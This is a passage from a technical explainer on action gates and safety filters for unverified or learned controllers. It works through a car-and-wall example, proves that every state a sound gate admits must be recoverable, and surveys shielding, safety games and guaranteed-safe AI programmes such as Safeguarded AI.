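# Recoverable fallback controllers and the offline proof that action gating needs

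## What an action gate is and what it promises

An action gate sits between a controller and the thing it controls. It receives each proposed action before it takes effect, and either passes it on or substitutes another. The controller can be any that nobody has proved safe, whether a human operator, a conventional program or a neural network. Engineers hope the gate will let them use a capable but unproven controller and still have a guarantee about how the whole system behaves.

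The arrangement is old in control engineering, where its names include run time assurance, safety filtering, shielding and sandboxing. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), opens with a case from an F-16 fighter. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The pilot was the unverified controller in this case, and an automatic collision-avoidance system, on the jets since late 2014, took over from him, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

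### A car and a wall

A car driving straight at a wall, an example that Hobbs and colleagues also use, is enough to fix nearly all the vocabulary. The *state* is whatever one must know now to predict what comes next. Here it is two numbers: the distance to the wall, d, in metres, and the speed towards it, v, in metres per second. An *action* is an acceleration a that the car holds for the next second, anywhere from −1 (full braking) to +1 (full throttle) metres per second squared. Those are feeble brakes, but they keep the arithmetic easy. The *model of the dynamics* is the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state:

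v⁺ = v + a

d⁺ = d − v − a/2

The general form is x⁺ = F(x, u), with x for the state and u for the action.

The *allowed set* contains the states that break no safety constraint at this moment. For the car, that means d ≥ 0, so it has not gone through the wall. This is a weak property, because a car heading for the wall at 100 miles an hour from two feet away is still in the allowed set but will leave it almost at once whatever the driver does. A *recoverable state* is an allowed state from which some controller can keep the system in the allowed set forever. Full braking from speed v takes v²/2 metres, so a car moving towards the wall is in a recoverable state exactly when v²/2 ≤ d.

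A set of states is *control-invariant* if every state in it has at least one available action that keeps the system in the set. The *viability kernel* is the largest control-invariant set inside the allowed set, and it consists of all the recoverable states. For the car, the kernel is the region v²/2 ≤ d, together with every allowed state in which the car stands still or backs away.

The *learned policy* is the unverified controller, such as a neural network trained to park close to the wall as fast as it can. The *fallback controller* supplies the action when the gate rejects a proposal. Here it brakes fully until the car stops, then holds it there. Its *recovery region* is the set of states from which this particular controller keeps the car in the allowed set forever. Full braking stops the car in the shortest distance, so for cars approaching the wall, the recovery region extends as far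 as the viability kernel. A fallback that brakes at half strength needs v² metres to stop, so its recovery region is smaller.

A *backup plan* is a finite sequence of actions, or a finite run of a fallback controller, that ends in a *terminal set*. The terminal set is control-invariant, usually small, and known beforehand. Braking to a standstill is a backup plan whose terminal set contains the states in which the car is parked on the near side of the wall. This set is control-invariant because a parked car can stay parked.

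Suppose the car is 12 metres from the wall, moving at 4 metres per second, and the policy proposes full throttle. The gate uses the model to predict the next state, which is 7.5 metres from the wall at 5 metres per second. Stopping from there would take 12.5 metres, so the gate rejects the action and brakes instead. This leaves the car 8.5 metres from the wall at 3 metres per second, where it needs 4.5 metres to stop. If the policy had proposed coasting, the next state would have been 8 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second. The gate would have allowed that, because the car would need exactly 8 metres to stop.

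That last verdict depends on the model being exact, but real cars meet slopes and wind. A *disturbance* is an influence on the next state that no controller chooses. Engineers write it as an extra input, x⁺ = F(x, u, w), and assume only that w stays within known bounds. A gate that allows for disturbance must accept an action only if the outcome is safe for every w within those bounds. If a slope can push the car forward by up to 0.2 metres per second squared, then in the worst case braking slows the car by only 0.8 metres per second squared. Stopping from 4 metres per second then takes 10 metres, so the gate must reject coasting.

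A gate is *sound* if no sequence of proposals can take the system out of the allowed set, given the model. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that keeps a car parked for good is sound. A *restrictive* gate refuses many actions that would have been safe, and users do not tolerate it for long. The designers of the F-16 system studied this problem in 1995 by having test pilots fly at the ground from various angles and speeds and pull up when they could no longer bear to wait. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late.

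### Proving the policy, or checking its actions

The traditional way to get a safety guarantee is to prove it about the controller, before deployment. Write π for the learned policy, so that π(x) is the action it proposes in state x. The claim to prove is that from every permitted starting state, and under every disturbance within bounds, a system that follows

x⁺ = F(x, π(x), w)

stays in the allowed set. This is *offline verification*, proof work that someone finishes before the system runs. The trouble is that π sits inside the formula. If π is a network with millions of weights, the proof has to cope with all of them, and Hobbs and colleagues observe that the complexity and changing nature of such controllers often rule out a rigorous guarantee. Testing is a poor substitute where the bar is high. Commercial aviation demands that designers show safety under any failure more likely than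 about one in a billion flight hours.

With a gate G in the loop the system follows a different rule:

x⁺ = F(x, G(x, u), w)

Here u is whatever the policy proposes. We must prove that the system stays in the allowed set for every sequence of proposals u. The proof doesn't involve π, although the claim appears stronger than the one about π because it covers all policies. It involves only the model, the gate and the fallback, and a person can design the gate and the fallback to be simple. Part of the verification also happens during operation, when the gate checks each proposal in the state where it arises. This is called *online verification*.

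### The promise and its caveat

Hobbs and colleagues draw two consequences from this. First, a gate backed by a proof keeps the whole system safe for all time, whichever primary controller (their term for the unverified one) the designer uses. Second, verification gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when that controller changes. This is a large benefit for learned policies, because developers retrain networks often and a proof about the old weights would not apply to the new ones.

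The promise is most literal in one of their examples, the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots that outsiders operate remotely by submitting their own code. Its operators cannot realistically verify each submission, and asking users to prove their programs correct would defeat the purpose of an open laboratory. So the operators treat every program as a black box and filter its commands. The filter intervenes more gently than the car's. When a command might lead to a collision, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest safe command and applies that instead. The planning model is simple enough for the operators to work out the required sets of states in advance.

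The same authors intend run time assurance to raise confidence in a system's safety, but not to replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller. They advise against using a gate where a simple controller would do the job or where the primary controller can feasibly be verified exhaustively, since a gate has drawbacks and failure modes of its own.

The gate promises safety whatever the policy does, but the promise depends on the model, so the quality of the policy still matters in practice. Hobbs and colleagues say that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system deviates from it by enough. A policy that relies on the gate at every step keeps the system near the edge of the recoverable states, where a small error in the model does the most harm, while a mostly sensible policy leaves some margin for such errors.

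### Gates in guaranteed-safe AI

The idea has spread from aircraft and robots to proposals for making advanced AI safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches with three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. In the car example, the world model is the dynamics and the safety specification is the allowed set.

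They treat the barrier between the AI system and the world, where the verifier has to approve any output, as a core feature of the family. In a footnote, they include both static verification (their term for proof before deployment) and runtime verification. A gate therefore qualifies in principle, but the definition doesn't require one.

They discuss fallbacks in a different context. They recommend watching a deployed system for signs that the world model is wrong, and disabling the AI if such signs appear. But nobody should switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so they say a guaranteed-safe system should have a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. In their sketch of an autonomous vehicle, the backup has to meet a smaller specification than the main system, and its world model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. This backup takes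 over when an assumption about the world fails, whereas an action gate's backup takes over when the gate cannot approve a proposed action. Both backups must work from whatever state the system is in at that moment.

The more exact condition appears in Dalrymple (2024), *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of a programme set up by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The thesis centres on a "gatekeeper", which can be confused with an action gate but is mainly a workflow that comes before deployment. AI systems help to build the world model and search for a proof, and people deploy the system only after a checker has inspected the proof. An action gate is one option inside that workflow. Dalrymple listed runtime verification as an alternative to training a single certifiable network. The system to certify would then be a composite that includes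 a verifier fast enough to run in real time.

Footnote 9 of the thesis explains how, citing a design known as the black-box simplex architecture. Before the system outputs any action, the verifier must certify that a backup controller will still very likely be able to bring the state back to a safe region after that action. If the certification fails or takes too long, the system switches to the backup. That switch is safe because the verifier established one step earlier that the backup could recover from the current state. Each step provides the guarantee that the next one needs, which is why Dalrymple could add that an inductive proof would certify the whole. The backup's only performance target is to be verifiably safe. Because recovery need only be "very likely", this guarantee is weaker than soundness as defined above, which allows no exceptions under the model.

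Dalrymple's (2024) revision of *Safeguarded AI* moved the backup from a footnote into the programme's objectives. The plan called for a backup policy that takes over when verification of the high-performance policy fails, and that trades task performance for stronger guarantees over a wider range of situations. Dalrymple also gave a reason to prefer runtime checks, namely that proving every possible case beforehand may require exponential computation. The target guarantees covered a finite horizon, which is again shorter than the "forever" in the definition of a recoverable state.

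*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's second version of the thesis, dated May 2026, reports that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, which was to have trained the policies and backups, and moved the £18 million earmarked for it to tools for mathematical modelling and formal verification. Ammann explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than the first thesis expected and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. Applications now start with cybersecurity. The composite design, in which someone certifies the joint behaviour of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, remains one possible form for later work on physical systems. The second version does not repeat the requirement from footnote 9 that every single action leave the backup able to recover. Both versions are research plans, and neither is evidence that a gate of this kind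 works at scale.

### An argument that gating only moves the work

Everything so far makes gating look like a way around a hard proof. There is a short argument that it is nothing of the sort:

1. A sound gate needs a safe fallback from every state it admits.
2. Those states therefore lie in a control-invariant set.
3. Designers must compute that set offline.

To *admit* a state is to let the system enter it. The reasoning behind the first premise is that a gate may have to reject the very next proposal, which helps only if a safe alternative exists. In the car example, if the gate let the policy reach 7.5 metres at 5 metres per second, the car would hit the wall even under full braking.

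The second premise is meant to follow from the first. If the system can stay safe forever from each admitted state, then from each of them some action leads to another state from which it can stay safe forever. A set of states like this is called "control-invariant".

The third premise is that someone has finished computing the boundary before the system first moves. The car's gate could check a proposal instantly because somebody had already worked out that v²/2 ≤ d marks the boundary. For a system with many more than two dimensions, finding the boundary may take a very large computation.

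If all three hold, gating lets the designers prove something about a set of states instead of about the network. They still need that proof at the same point in the project as the one they had hoped to avoid.

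## Why every state a gate admits must be recoverable

The first two premises are mathematical claims, and a short proof establishes both. Building a gate that ignores them is the easiest way to see why they matter.

### A gate that checks only the next state

The simplest gate predicts the next state, passes the proposed action if that state is in the allowed set, and otherwise brakes. Suppose a gate like this controls the car from the previous section, but now decides twice a second, so that each acceleration lasts half a second:

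v⁺ = v + a/2

d⁺ = d − v/2 − a/8

The car is 2 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 1.9 metres per second. Full braking would stop it in 1.9²/2 = 1.805 metres, so the state is recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues put the wall at x = 0 and the car at negative x. In their notation, this state is x = −2, v = 1.9, and the condition v²/2 ≤ d becomes v² ≤ −2x.

The policy proposes full throttle. The gate predicts that the car will be 0.925 metres from the wall, moving at 2.4 metres per second. It passes the action because the car would not yet have hit the wall, but stopping from there takes 2.88 metres. At its next decision, the gate predicts a collision for every available acceleration, including full braking. It applies full braking, and the car hits the wall 0.42 seconds later at just under 2 metres per second.

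A gate that checks recoverability compares the 2.88 metres the car would need to stop with the 0.925 metres it would have left, and refuses the action. It brakes instead, which leaves the car 1.175 metres from the wall at 1.4 metres per second, where it needs 0.98 metres to stop. The gate would also refuse coasting, but it would accept gentler braking than it applies itself, down to about 0.78 metres per second squared.

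Both cases used the same model and brakes, but the faulty gate tested for membership of the wrong set. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of gates for mobile phone networks, calls this a common error in applied work and explains that a gate that waits until the fallback can no longer recover will always act too late. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) notes that a system can stay in the viability kernel indefinitely, but fails within a finite time once it leaves.

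### The proof

The car has a handy formula for its recoverable states. Most systems don't, but the requirement holds for them as well.

Let A be the allowed set. As before, the system follows x⁺ = F(x, G(x, u), w), where G is the gate, u is a proposal and w is a disturbance. The gate chooses its action before the disturbance is known. Suppose the gate is sound when the system starts in a state x₀. Let R be the set of states the gate admits, meaning all states the system can reach from x₀, in any number of steps, under some sequence of proposals and disturbances.

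R lies inside the allowed set A. If a state in R were outside A, the proposals and disturbances that lead to it would take the system out of A, and the gate would not be sound.

R is also control-invariant. For any state x in R and any proposal p, such as full throttle, the gate returns an action a = G(x, p). For each disturbance w, the next state is F(x, a, w). The system can reach this state from x₀ by following the proposals and disturbances that led to x, and then p and w. So F(x, a, w) is in R for every w, which means a keeps the system in R.

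This proves the second premise. Since R is a control-invariant set inside A, it lies in the viability kernel, and every state the gate admits is recoverable.

The first premise follows from the same construction. Imagine a policy that proposes full throttle in every state, forever. The actions that come out of the gate then define a controller,

κ(x) = G(x, p)

and this controller keeps the system in A forever from every state in R. A sound gate therefore always contains a safe fallback, even if nobody designed one as a separate component.

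Conversely, any control-invariant set C inside A gives a sound gate if the system starts in C. The gate passes a proposal if every possible next state is in C, and otherwise substitutes an action that keeps the system in C. Such an action exists because C is control-invariant. Each step therefore keeps the system in C, so by induction it never leaves A.

A sound gate exists for a given starting state exactly when that state belongs to some control-invariant set C inside A. The choice of C determines how restrictive the gate is. If C contains only the states in which the car is parked, the car never moves. If C is the whole viability kernel, the gate blocks an action only when allowing it could make a crash unavoidable.

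*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls a gate that uses the whole kernel a perfect safety filter. It proves that a policy trained behind such a gate can approach the long-run performance of the best policy that never fails. This answers the common worry that gating must reduce performance, but only for a gate that almost nobody can build exactly.

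They also give what is probably the closest published relative of the necessity proof, in a probabilistic setting. It shows that from a state outside the largest control-invariant set, no *stationary* policy (one whose choice depends only on the present state) can avoid failure with probability one. The proof is by contradiction. The states from which a given policy avoids failure with probability one form a control-invariant set, because from each of them the policy can lead only to others in the set. If this set contained a state outside the largest control-invariant set, the union of the two would be a larger control-invariant set, which is impossible.

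### Gates that remember

The lemma about stationary policies doesn't cover a gate with memory, because that gate's action depends on more than the present state. The lemma therefore leaves open whether a gate could avoid the requirement by storing a good plan, which might make it safe where a gate without memory would not be.

The result still holds if the gate has memory, and the proof needs only a small change. Let m be the contents of the memory. The gate now takes a state, a memory and a proposal, and returns an action and a new memory m′. Let R be the set of states x that appear in at least one pair (x, m) that can occur. For any x in R, take one such pair and a proposal p, for which the gate returns an action a and the memory m′. For every disturbance w, the pair (F(x, a, w), m′) can also occur, so F(x, a, w) is in R. The action a therefore keeps the system in R, so R is control-invariant.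 The argument covers clocks, counters and logs of past readings, because all are forms of memory.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that memory does help in another way. Dalrymple's footnote cites their design. The gate stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked. At each step a second controller, also unverified, suggests a new sequence that begins with the policy's proposed action. The gate accepts the new sequence only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that under every disturbance the system stays in the allowed set while it follows the commands and for as long as it then repeats the last one. The gate then executes the first command of whichever sequence it holds and keeps the rest.

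The safety proof shows by induction that the gate always has a safe sequence to fall back on, whatever the two controllers do. If the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state, then after its first command runs, the remainder is permanently safe from the next state. The gate replaces a stored sequence only with another that is permanently safe.

The states from which some permanently safe sequence exists form a control-invariant set inside A, as the second premise requires. But the gate never computes that set. At each step it needs only one permanently safe sequence from the current state. This already somewhat weakens the third premise, which says that designers must compute the set offline.

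The induction also needs a first step. Mehmood and colleagues assume that the gate starts with a permanently safe sequence. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a gate that also stores a control sequence, one that ends in a known control-invariant set, but this gate establishes the first step as it runs. If it admits the policy's first action, it has found a safe sequence, and the guarantee holds from then on. No gate can protect a car that starts two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour, because no safe sequence exists.

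### Existence, adequacy and knowledge

"There is a safe fallback from this state" can mean that a safe continuation exists, that the fallback controller in use provides one, or that the gate can verify that the controller provides one. It is easy to prove one of these and then rely on another.

Suppose a car is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second, and its fallback brakes at half strength. The fallback needs 16 metres to stop the car, so the car hits the wall. Existence still holds, because full braking would have stopped the car in 8 metres, but the fallback is not adequate.

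The car might instead have a fallback that brakes fully, but a rangefinder that can be off by 3 metres in either direction. When the rangefinder shows 10 metres, the true distance could be 7, so the gate cannot confirm that the fallback would stop the car in time, even though it would. Al-Eryani points out that a gate need not reconstruct the whole state, as long as it can determine which side of the safety boundary the state is on.

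The standard definitions separate existence from adequacy. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), which is about controlling a body's orientation, distinguishes the viability kernel from a set that stays invariant under one given control law, and notes that any such set lies inside the kernel. Designers accept the smaller set because the kernel is often too difficult to compute. Some definitions also explicitly require the strategy to be known. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) treats the actions of other road users as the disturbance, and assumes a set of collision-free states from which the car has a *known* strategy for staying in the set indefinitely.

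Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems, and a comparison of their assumptions shows what each of the three claims is for. The safety theorem needs a safe sequence at the start and a gate that never accepts an unsafe one. It doesn't require the second controller to be any good. The other theorem says when the policy will keep control at every step, and it needs much more:

- Every action that the policy proposes must leave a permanently safe sequence available (existence).
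- The second controller must find such a sequence whenever there is one (adequacy).
- The gate must accept every permanently safe sequence that it receives (knowledge).

If the fallback controller misses a safe sequence, or the gate fails to recognise one, the gate becomes more restrictive but stays sound. The dangerous mistake is to accept an action because some other controller could keep the system safe afterwards, when the fallback cannot.

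An experiment by Oh and colleagues shows that the way a gate establishes that its fallback will work matters a great deal. They trained policies for a simulated wheeled robot on two tasks: reaching a goal among pillars, and circling as fast as possible inside a square wall. They also trained one neural network to act as the fallback and another to estimate how safe each state is.

One of their gates relied on that estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and passed the action only if the robot reached a known safe state, in practice a near standstill, within that time. The gate that relied on the estimate allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with two training methods that used no gate. The gate that simulated the fallback allowed none in five training runs on each of the two tasks. The fallback was a learned network with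 no proof, and nobody had explicitly trained it to stop, but the simulation checked whether it would, one state at a time. They tested both gates only in simulation, so the results don't show how well either works with an inaccurate model.

A controller also needs to know that recoverability is deteriorating while it still has the time and power to respond. *RAYA* (2026), a control framework for quadrotors and autonomous vehicles, uses a learned signal meant to give that warning. It improved survival rates over 7,200 simulated episodes per controller. A signal like this can reduce failures, but it does not guarantee that every state a gate admits is recoverable.

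The proof shows that if a gate is sound, a safe continuation exists from every state it admits, and the gate's own substitutions provide one. But a gate could be sound without anybody knowing it, for example if somebody guessed a threshold that happens to be right. To offer a *guarantee*, someone or something has to establish that the fallback works, and only the third premise determines when this must happen.

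### Missions that end

The proof assumes that the system runs forever, but most systems eventually stop. If a mission has n steps left, the states a gate admits need only be ones from which some controller can keep the system in the allowed set for n more steps. Call the set of such states Kₙ. K₀ is the allowed set, and a state is in Kₙ₊₁ if it is allowed and some action leads from it into Kₙ under every disturbance.

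These sets can be much larger than the viability kernel. A car 3 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second is not recoverable, because it needs 4.5 metres to stop. If the mission ends in one second, though, the state is acceptable, because full braking leaves the car half a metre from the wall when the time runs out. This advantage shrinks as the mission gets longer. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that the finite-horizon answer depends on the time remaining, and that if the calculation converges as the horizon grows, its limit is the largest set in which the robot can remain safe indefinitely.

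The objection is correct, because a finite mission needs less than the premises state. The reasoning behind the premises still holds if we count time as part of the state. A sound gate must then keep the system in Kₙ whenever n steps remain, so designers must work with a chain of sets, each leading into the next, instead of a single set. The finite-horizon guarantees in Dalrymple's revised thesis are of this kind.

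The saving is useful only if nothing that happens after the mission ends matters. The car half a metre from the wall is still moving at 2 metres per second when the mission ends, so it would hit the wall soon afterwards. If a mission ends with the car parked or the aircraft on the ground, those end states form a terminal set, and the guarantee extends indefinitely.

Other fallbacks work for a short mission but fail in a long one. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, one spacecraft must keep its distance from another without running out of fuel. A fallback that fires thrusters to keep the craft away satisfies both constraints until the tank is empty. Hobbs and colleagues instead construct backup sets of positions and orbits that the craft can keep with its thrusters off.

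### A fixed look-ahead

Another shortcut is for the gate to check only a fixed time ahead, even though the system runs indefinitely. Suppose a gate admits any state from which one second of simulated full braking avoids a collision. The policy proposes an action that would leave the car 3 metres from the wall, moving toward it at 3 metres per second. The simulation ends with the car half a metre short of the wall, so the gate admits the state. The real car then brakes as hard as it can and hits the wall after about 1.27 seconds, shortly after the time the simulation covered.

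The same gap appears in traffic research. *Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow* (2023) observes that a vehicle may choose a speed that avoids collisions until the end of its planning horizon but leads to one immediately afterwards. The planner in that study penalizes final speeds that leave little time before a collision. The penalty discourages such plans but cannot guarantee that the planner rejects them, because a large enough benefit elsewhere could outweigh it.

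Looking further ahead sometimes solves the problem. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) reports experiments with autonomous vehicles among moving obstacles. Ruling out every state in which a collision has become inevitable would have required reasoning over an infinite horizon, which was not feasible. A much longer look-ahead eliminated all the collisions in later runs, but the safety controller took over far more often. Those runs don't show that the same horizon would be long enough in others.

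Full braking from speed v takes the car v seconds, so if its top speed is 10 metres per second, a ten-second simulation is always long enough for the car to stop. The check is then correct because the simulation has in effect reached a terminal set.

The standard repair is to require that every state the gate admits be recoverable. A gate that plans over a finite horizon guarantees safety provided each plan ends in a control-invariant set, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory. Massiani and colleagues add that designers who leave out this terminal condition typically have to assume that the system can always be steered to a nearby resting point, which already implies that the states in question are recoverable.

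With a terminal condition, the one-second gate rejects the state at 3 metres and 3 metres per second because the car would still be moving when the simulation ended. The gate is now sound but very restrictive, since it rejects every state in which the car approaches the wall faster than 1 metre per second, even from a kilometre away. A longer horizon makes it less restrictive, whereas without a terminal condition designers have to hope that a longer horizon will make it safe.

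### Trusting the policy a little

The proof allows for the worst possible proposals. This may seem too pessimistic, since nobody deliberately deploys a policy that drives at walls. If the policy always brakes in time, even the gate that checks only the next state is enough.

We can see how restrictive this assumption is by repeating the construction with a particular policy π. Let R now contain only the states that the system can reach when every proposal comes from π, and suppose that all of them are allowed. From any x in R, the action G(x, π(x)) leads to a state in R under every disturbance, so R is still control-invariant and every state in it is still recoverable. The same is true of the reachable states of any system that stays safe indefinitely, with or without a gate.

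The policy now provides the safe continuation, so the fallback no longer has to. But then someone has to prove that the policy brakes in time in every state it can reach. The formula therefore includes π again, and each retraining would again require a new proof.

Designers can get some of the benefit by enforcing the assumption themselves. If they expect the policy never to use full throttle near the wall, they can install a limiter that prevents it. The limiter is then part of the gate, and they can reason about it without looking inside the network.

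### When every allowed state is recoverable

In some systems the gap between allowed and recoverable states disappears. Al-Eryani's learned policy manages the load on cells in a mobile network, where x measures how far a cell's load is from its target. Reduced to a single cell without disturbance, the model is

x⁺ = ρx + u

with ρ greater than 1, so that any deviation grows unless something pushes against it. The allowed set is |x| ≤ L, and the fallback can push with a strength of at most b, so |u| ≤ b.

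Recovery is hardest at the edge, x = L. There the load would grow to ρL in one step, so the fallback has to push back by at least (ρ − 1)L to keep it within the limit. If b ≥ (ρ − 1)L, it can do this, and from any other allowed state it can hold the load still by applying u = −(ρ − 1)x. Every allowed state is then recoverable, so the gate that checks only the next state is sound here, even though it failed in the car example.

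If b is smaller, only states with |x| ≤ b/(ρ − 1) are recoverable. Beyond that bound, the load grows even with the fallback at full strength. One of Al-Eryani's models has ρ = 1.08 and a limit of 1, so the required strength is 0.08. With half that strength, only states with |x| ≤ 0.5 are recoverable. A load of 0.9 is still allowed, but it passes the limit three steps later whatever the fallback does.

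The same example shows that no fixed look-ahead is long enough in general. A load of 0.51 is barely outside the recoverable region and takes 51 steps to pass the limit under full fallback, so a gate that simulates 50 steps would admit it. A gate that simulates 80 steps would reject that load but admit a load of 0.501, which takes 81. The car's top speed bounded how long an unrecoverable state could look safe, but there is no such bound here.

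If disturbances can increase the load by up to a fixed amount at each step, the fallback needs that much extra strength to hold the load at the edge. Disturbances also make a stored sequence of commands useless as a permanent backup, because the effect of an early disturbance grows by a factor of ρ at every later step and a fixed sequence cannot respond. From every state, some disturbance would eventually push the load over the limit, even though a fallback that reacts to the current load could hold it. Having a fallback is again not enough for the gate, since even one that is strong enough can fail if it cannot react.

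Stronger brakes shorten a car's stopping distance, but no brakes could close the gap between the two sets. A car can always be too fast and too close to the wall to stop, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. In the network, an action changes the constrained quantity itself within one step. Al-Eryani therefore warns that limits on what a fallback can do are not enough to separate the two sets. When the fallback is strong enough, designers need to prove only a single inequality between its strength and (ρ − 1)L before deployment.

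## Computing the full set of recoverable states in advance

A designer can work out the recoverable states by hand for the car and the mobile-network cell, but few systems are so simple. For the rest, the third premise, taken literally, requires computing the whole viability kernel before deployment. A short algorithm does this for any finite system, but the computation it needs grows with the number of states, which is often enormous.

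### Deleting states until nothing changes

The algorithm starts with the allowed set and deletes every state from which no action is certain to lead to a state still in the set. These deletions may leave other states without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats the step on what remains and stops when a round deletes nothing.

A whole-number version of the car shows the algorithm at work. The action u is −1, 0 or 1, the speed v cannot fall below 0, and

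v⁺ = v + u

d⁺ = d − v⁺

Suppose the top speed is 4 and the car is never more than 20 from the wall. Then there are 21 distances and 5 speeds, so there are 105 allowed states.

At speed 4, a car that brakes drops to speed 3 and moves 3 closer to the wall. If it starts less than 3 from the wall, it will hit the wall whatever it does, so the first round deletes those states. The first round also shows that a car at speed 3 needs a distance of 2. A car at speed 4 must therefore have 2 left after its first braking step, so the second round raises its required distance from 3 to 5. The second round also raises the requirement at speed 3 from 2 to 3, so the third round raises the requirement at speed 4 to 6. The fourth round changes nothing.

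| Smallest distance still in the set | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| After round 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The algorithm has deleted ten states and kept 95. The final row follows the formula v(v − 1)/2, the whole-number counterpart of v²/2.

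The remaining states form a control-invariant set, because the last round would have deleted any state without an action that stays inside. They also form the largest control-invariant subset of the allowed set, because the algorithm never deletes a state from any such subset C. All of C is present at the start, and while it is, each state in C has an action that leads back into C, so no round deletes any of them.

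After n rounds, the algorithm has computed Kₙ, the set of states from which the system can stay in the allowed set for n more steps, as in the discussion of missions that end. A designer who stops too early gets an unsound gate. After two rounds, for example, the set still contains the state with distance 5 and speed 4. Braking from there takes the car to distance 2 at speed 3, then to distance 0 at speed 2, then into the wall.

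Once the table is finished, the gate does very little work while the system runs. If the car is 9 from the wall at speed 3 and the policy proposes to accelerate, the next state would have distance 5 and speed 4. The table requires a distance of at least 6 at that speed, so the gate blocks the action. Coasting would lead to distance 6 at speed 3, which the table allows. Retraining the policy leaves the table valid, but worn brakes or a second obstacle would change the model or the allowed set, and the table would have to be recomputed.

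### Safety games and shields

Computer scientists call this problem a *safety game* between the system and its environment. The system wins if it avoids unsafe states forever, and the environment wins if it forces the system into one. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the system can win. If the environment's moves are the disturbances, the winning region is the viability kernel.

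Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, used safety games to build action gates, which they call shields, for learned policies. Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Because of this last rule, the state has to include how long ago the valve moved. The resulting game has 602 states.

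The gate from this game blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it there breaks no rule immediately, but up to 6 litres could enter before the valve is allowed to close again. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the gate blocks no more than it must: for every action it blocks, some environment consistent with the model would give a non-zero chance of a later violation, whatever the policy did next.

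The policy's task in this example is to save energy, and nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, but the game doesn't need this information because it leaves the heater out. How much computation a shield takes depends on the safety rules and on a coarse model of the surroundings, so a system with a huge state may have a small safety problem. But the coarse model has to include everything the real tank can do. If the tank does something the model excludes, the game counts as won from then on and the gate provides no further guarantees.

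For a finite game, the computation can be done in time proportional to the number of transitions, as *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) records. A faster method than the repeated sweeps in the table keeps a count of the actions that are still safe in each state. When it deletes a state, it lowers the counts of the states that lead there and deletes any whose count reaches zero, so it handles each transition only once. The deleted states are those from which the environment can force a failure, a set called the environment's *attractor*. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the same linear bound for attractors. In these games one player or the other can always force a win, so every state outside the attractor belongs to the winning region. *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) describes game-solving tools that use this fact.

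Even a linear-time algorithm is too slow if there are too many transitions. A controller with 40 on-off variables has about 1.1 trillion states, although its description may fit on a page. In several applications, including the scheduling of programs on multiprocessor computers, the game is at least exponentially larger than its description (Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer, *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, 2014). When a circuit describes the game, the problem is complete for the class EXP (Brenguier, *AbsSynthe*, 2014). This means it is among the hardest problems that computers can solve in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time.

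Practical tools use formulas that describe many states at once instead of listing each state, much as d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 describes all 95 states of the car. They usually store the formulas in a compact data structure called a binary decision diagram. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015) attributes most of the tools' scalability to this approach but notes that the diagrams can grow too large.

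Checking a proposed set is easier than finding one, because a single round is enough to confirm that every state in it has an action that stays inside. Anyone who trusts the check therefore doesn't need to trust the program that searches for the set. According to *The 4th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2017)* (2017), tools could submit their winning region along with their solution to make the solution easier to verify.

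Software now automates much of this. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates a model of a small grid world from a single command and computes the risk of every action in every state. The user can set a tolerated risk, such as 1% or 0.1%. In a world with slippery ground and lava, gates with those thresholds kept violations rare, while an agent without a gate learned the task but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The tool makes modelling much less work, but it still computes a risk for every state-action pair.

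### When the deletions never end

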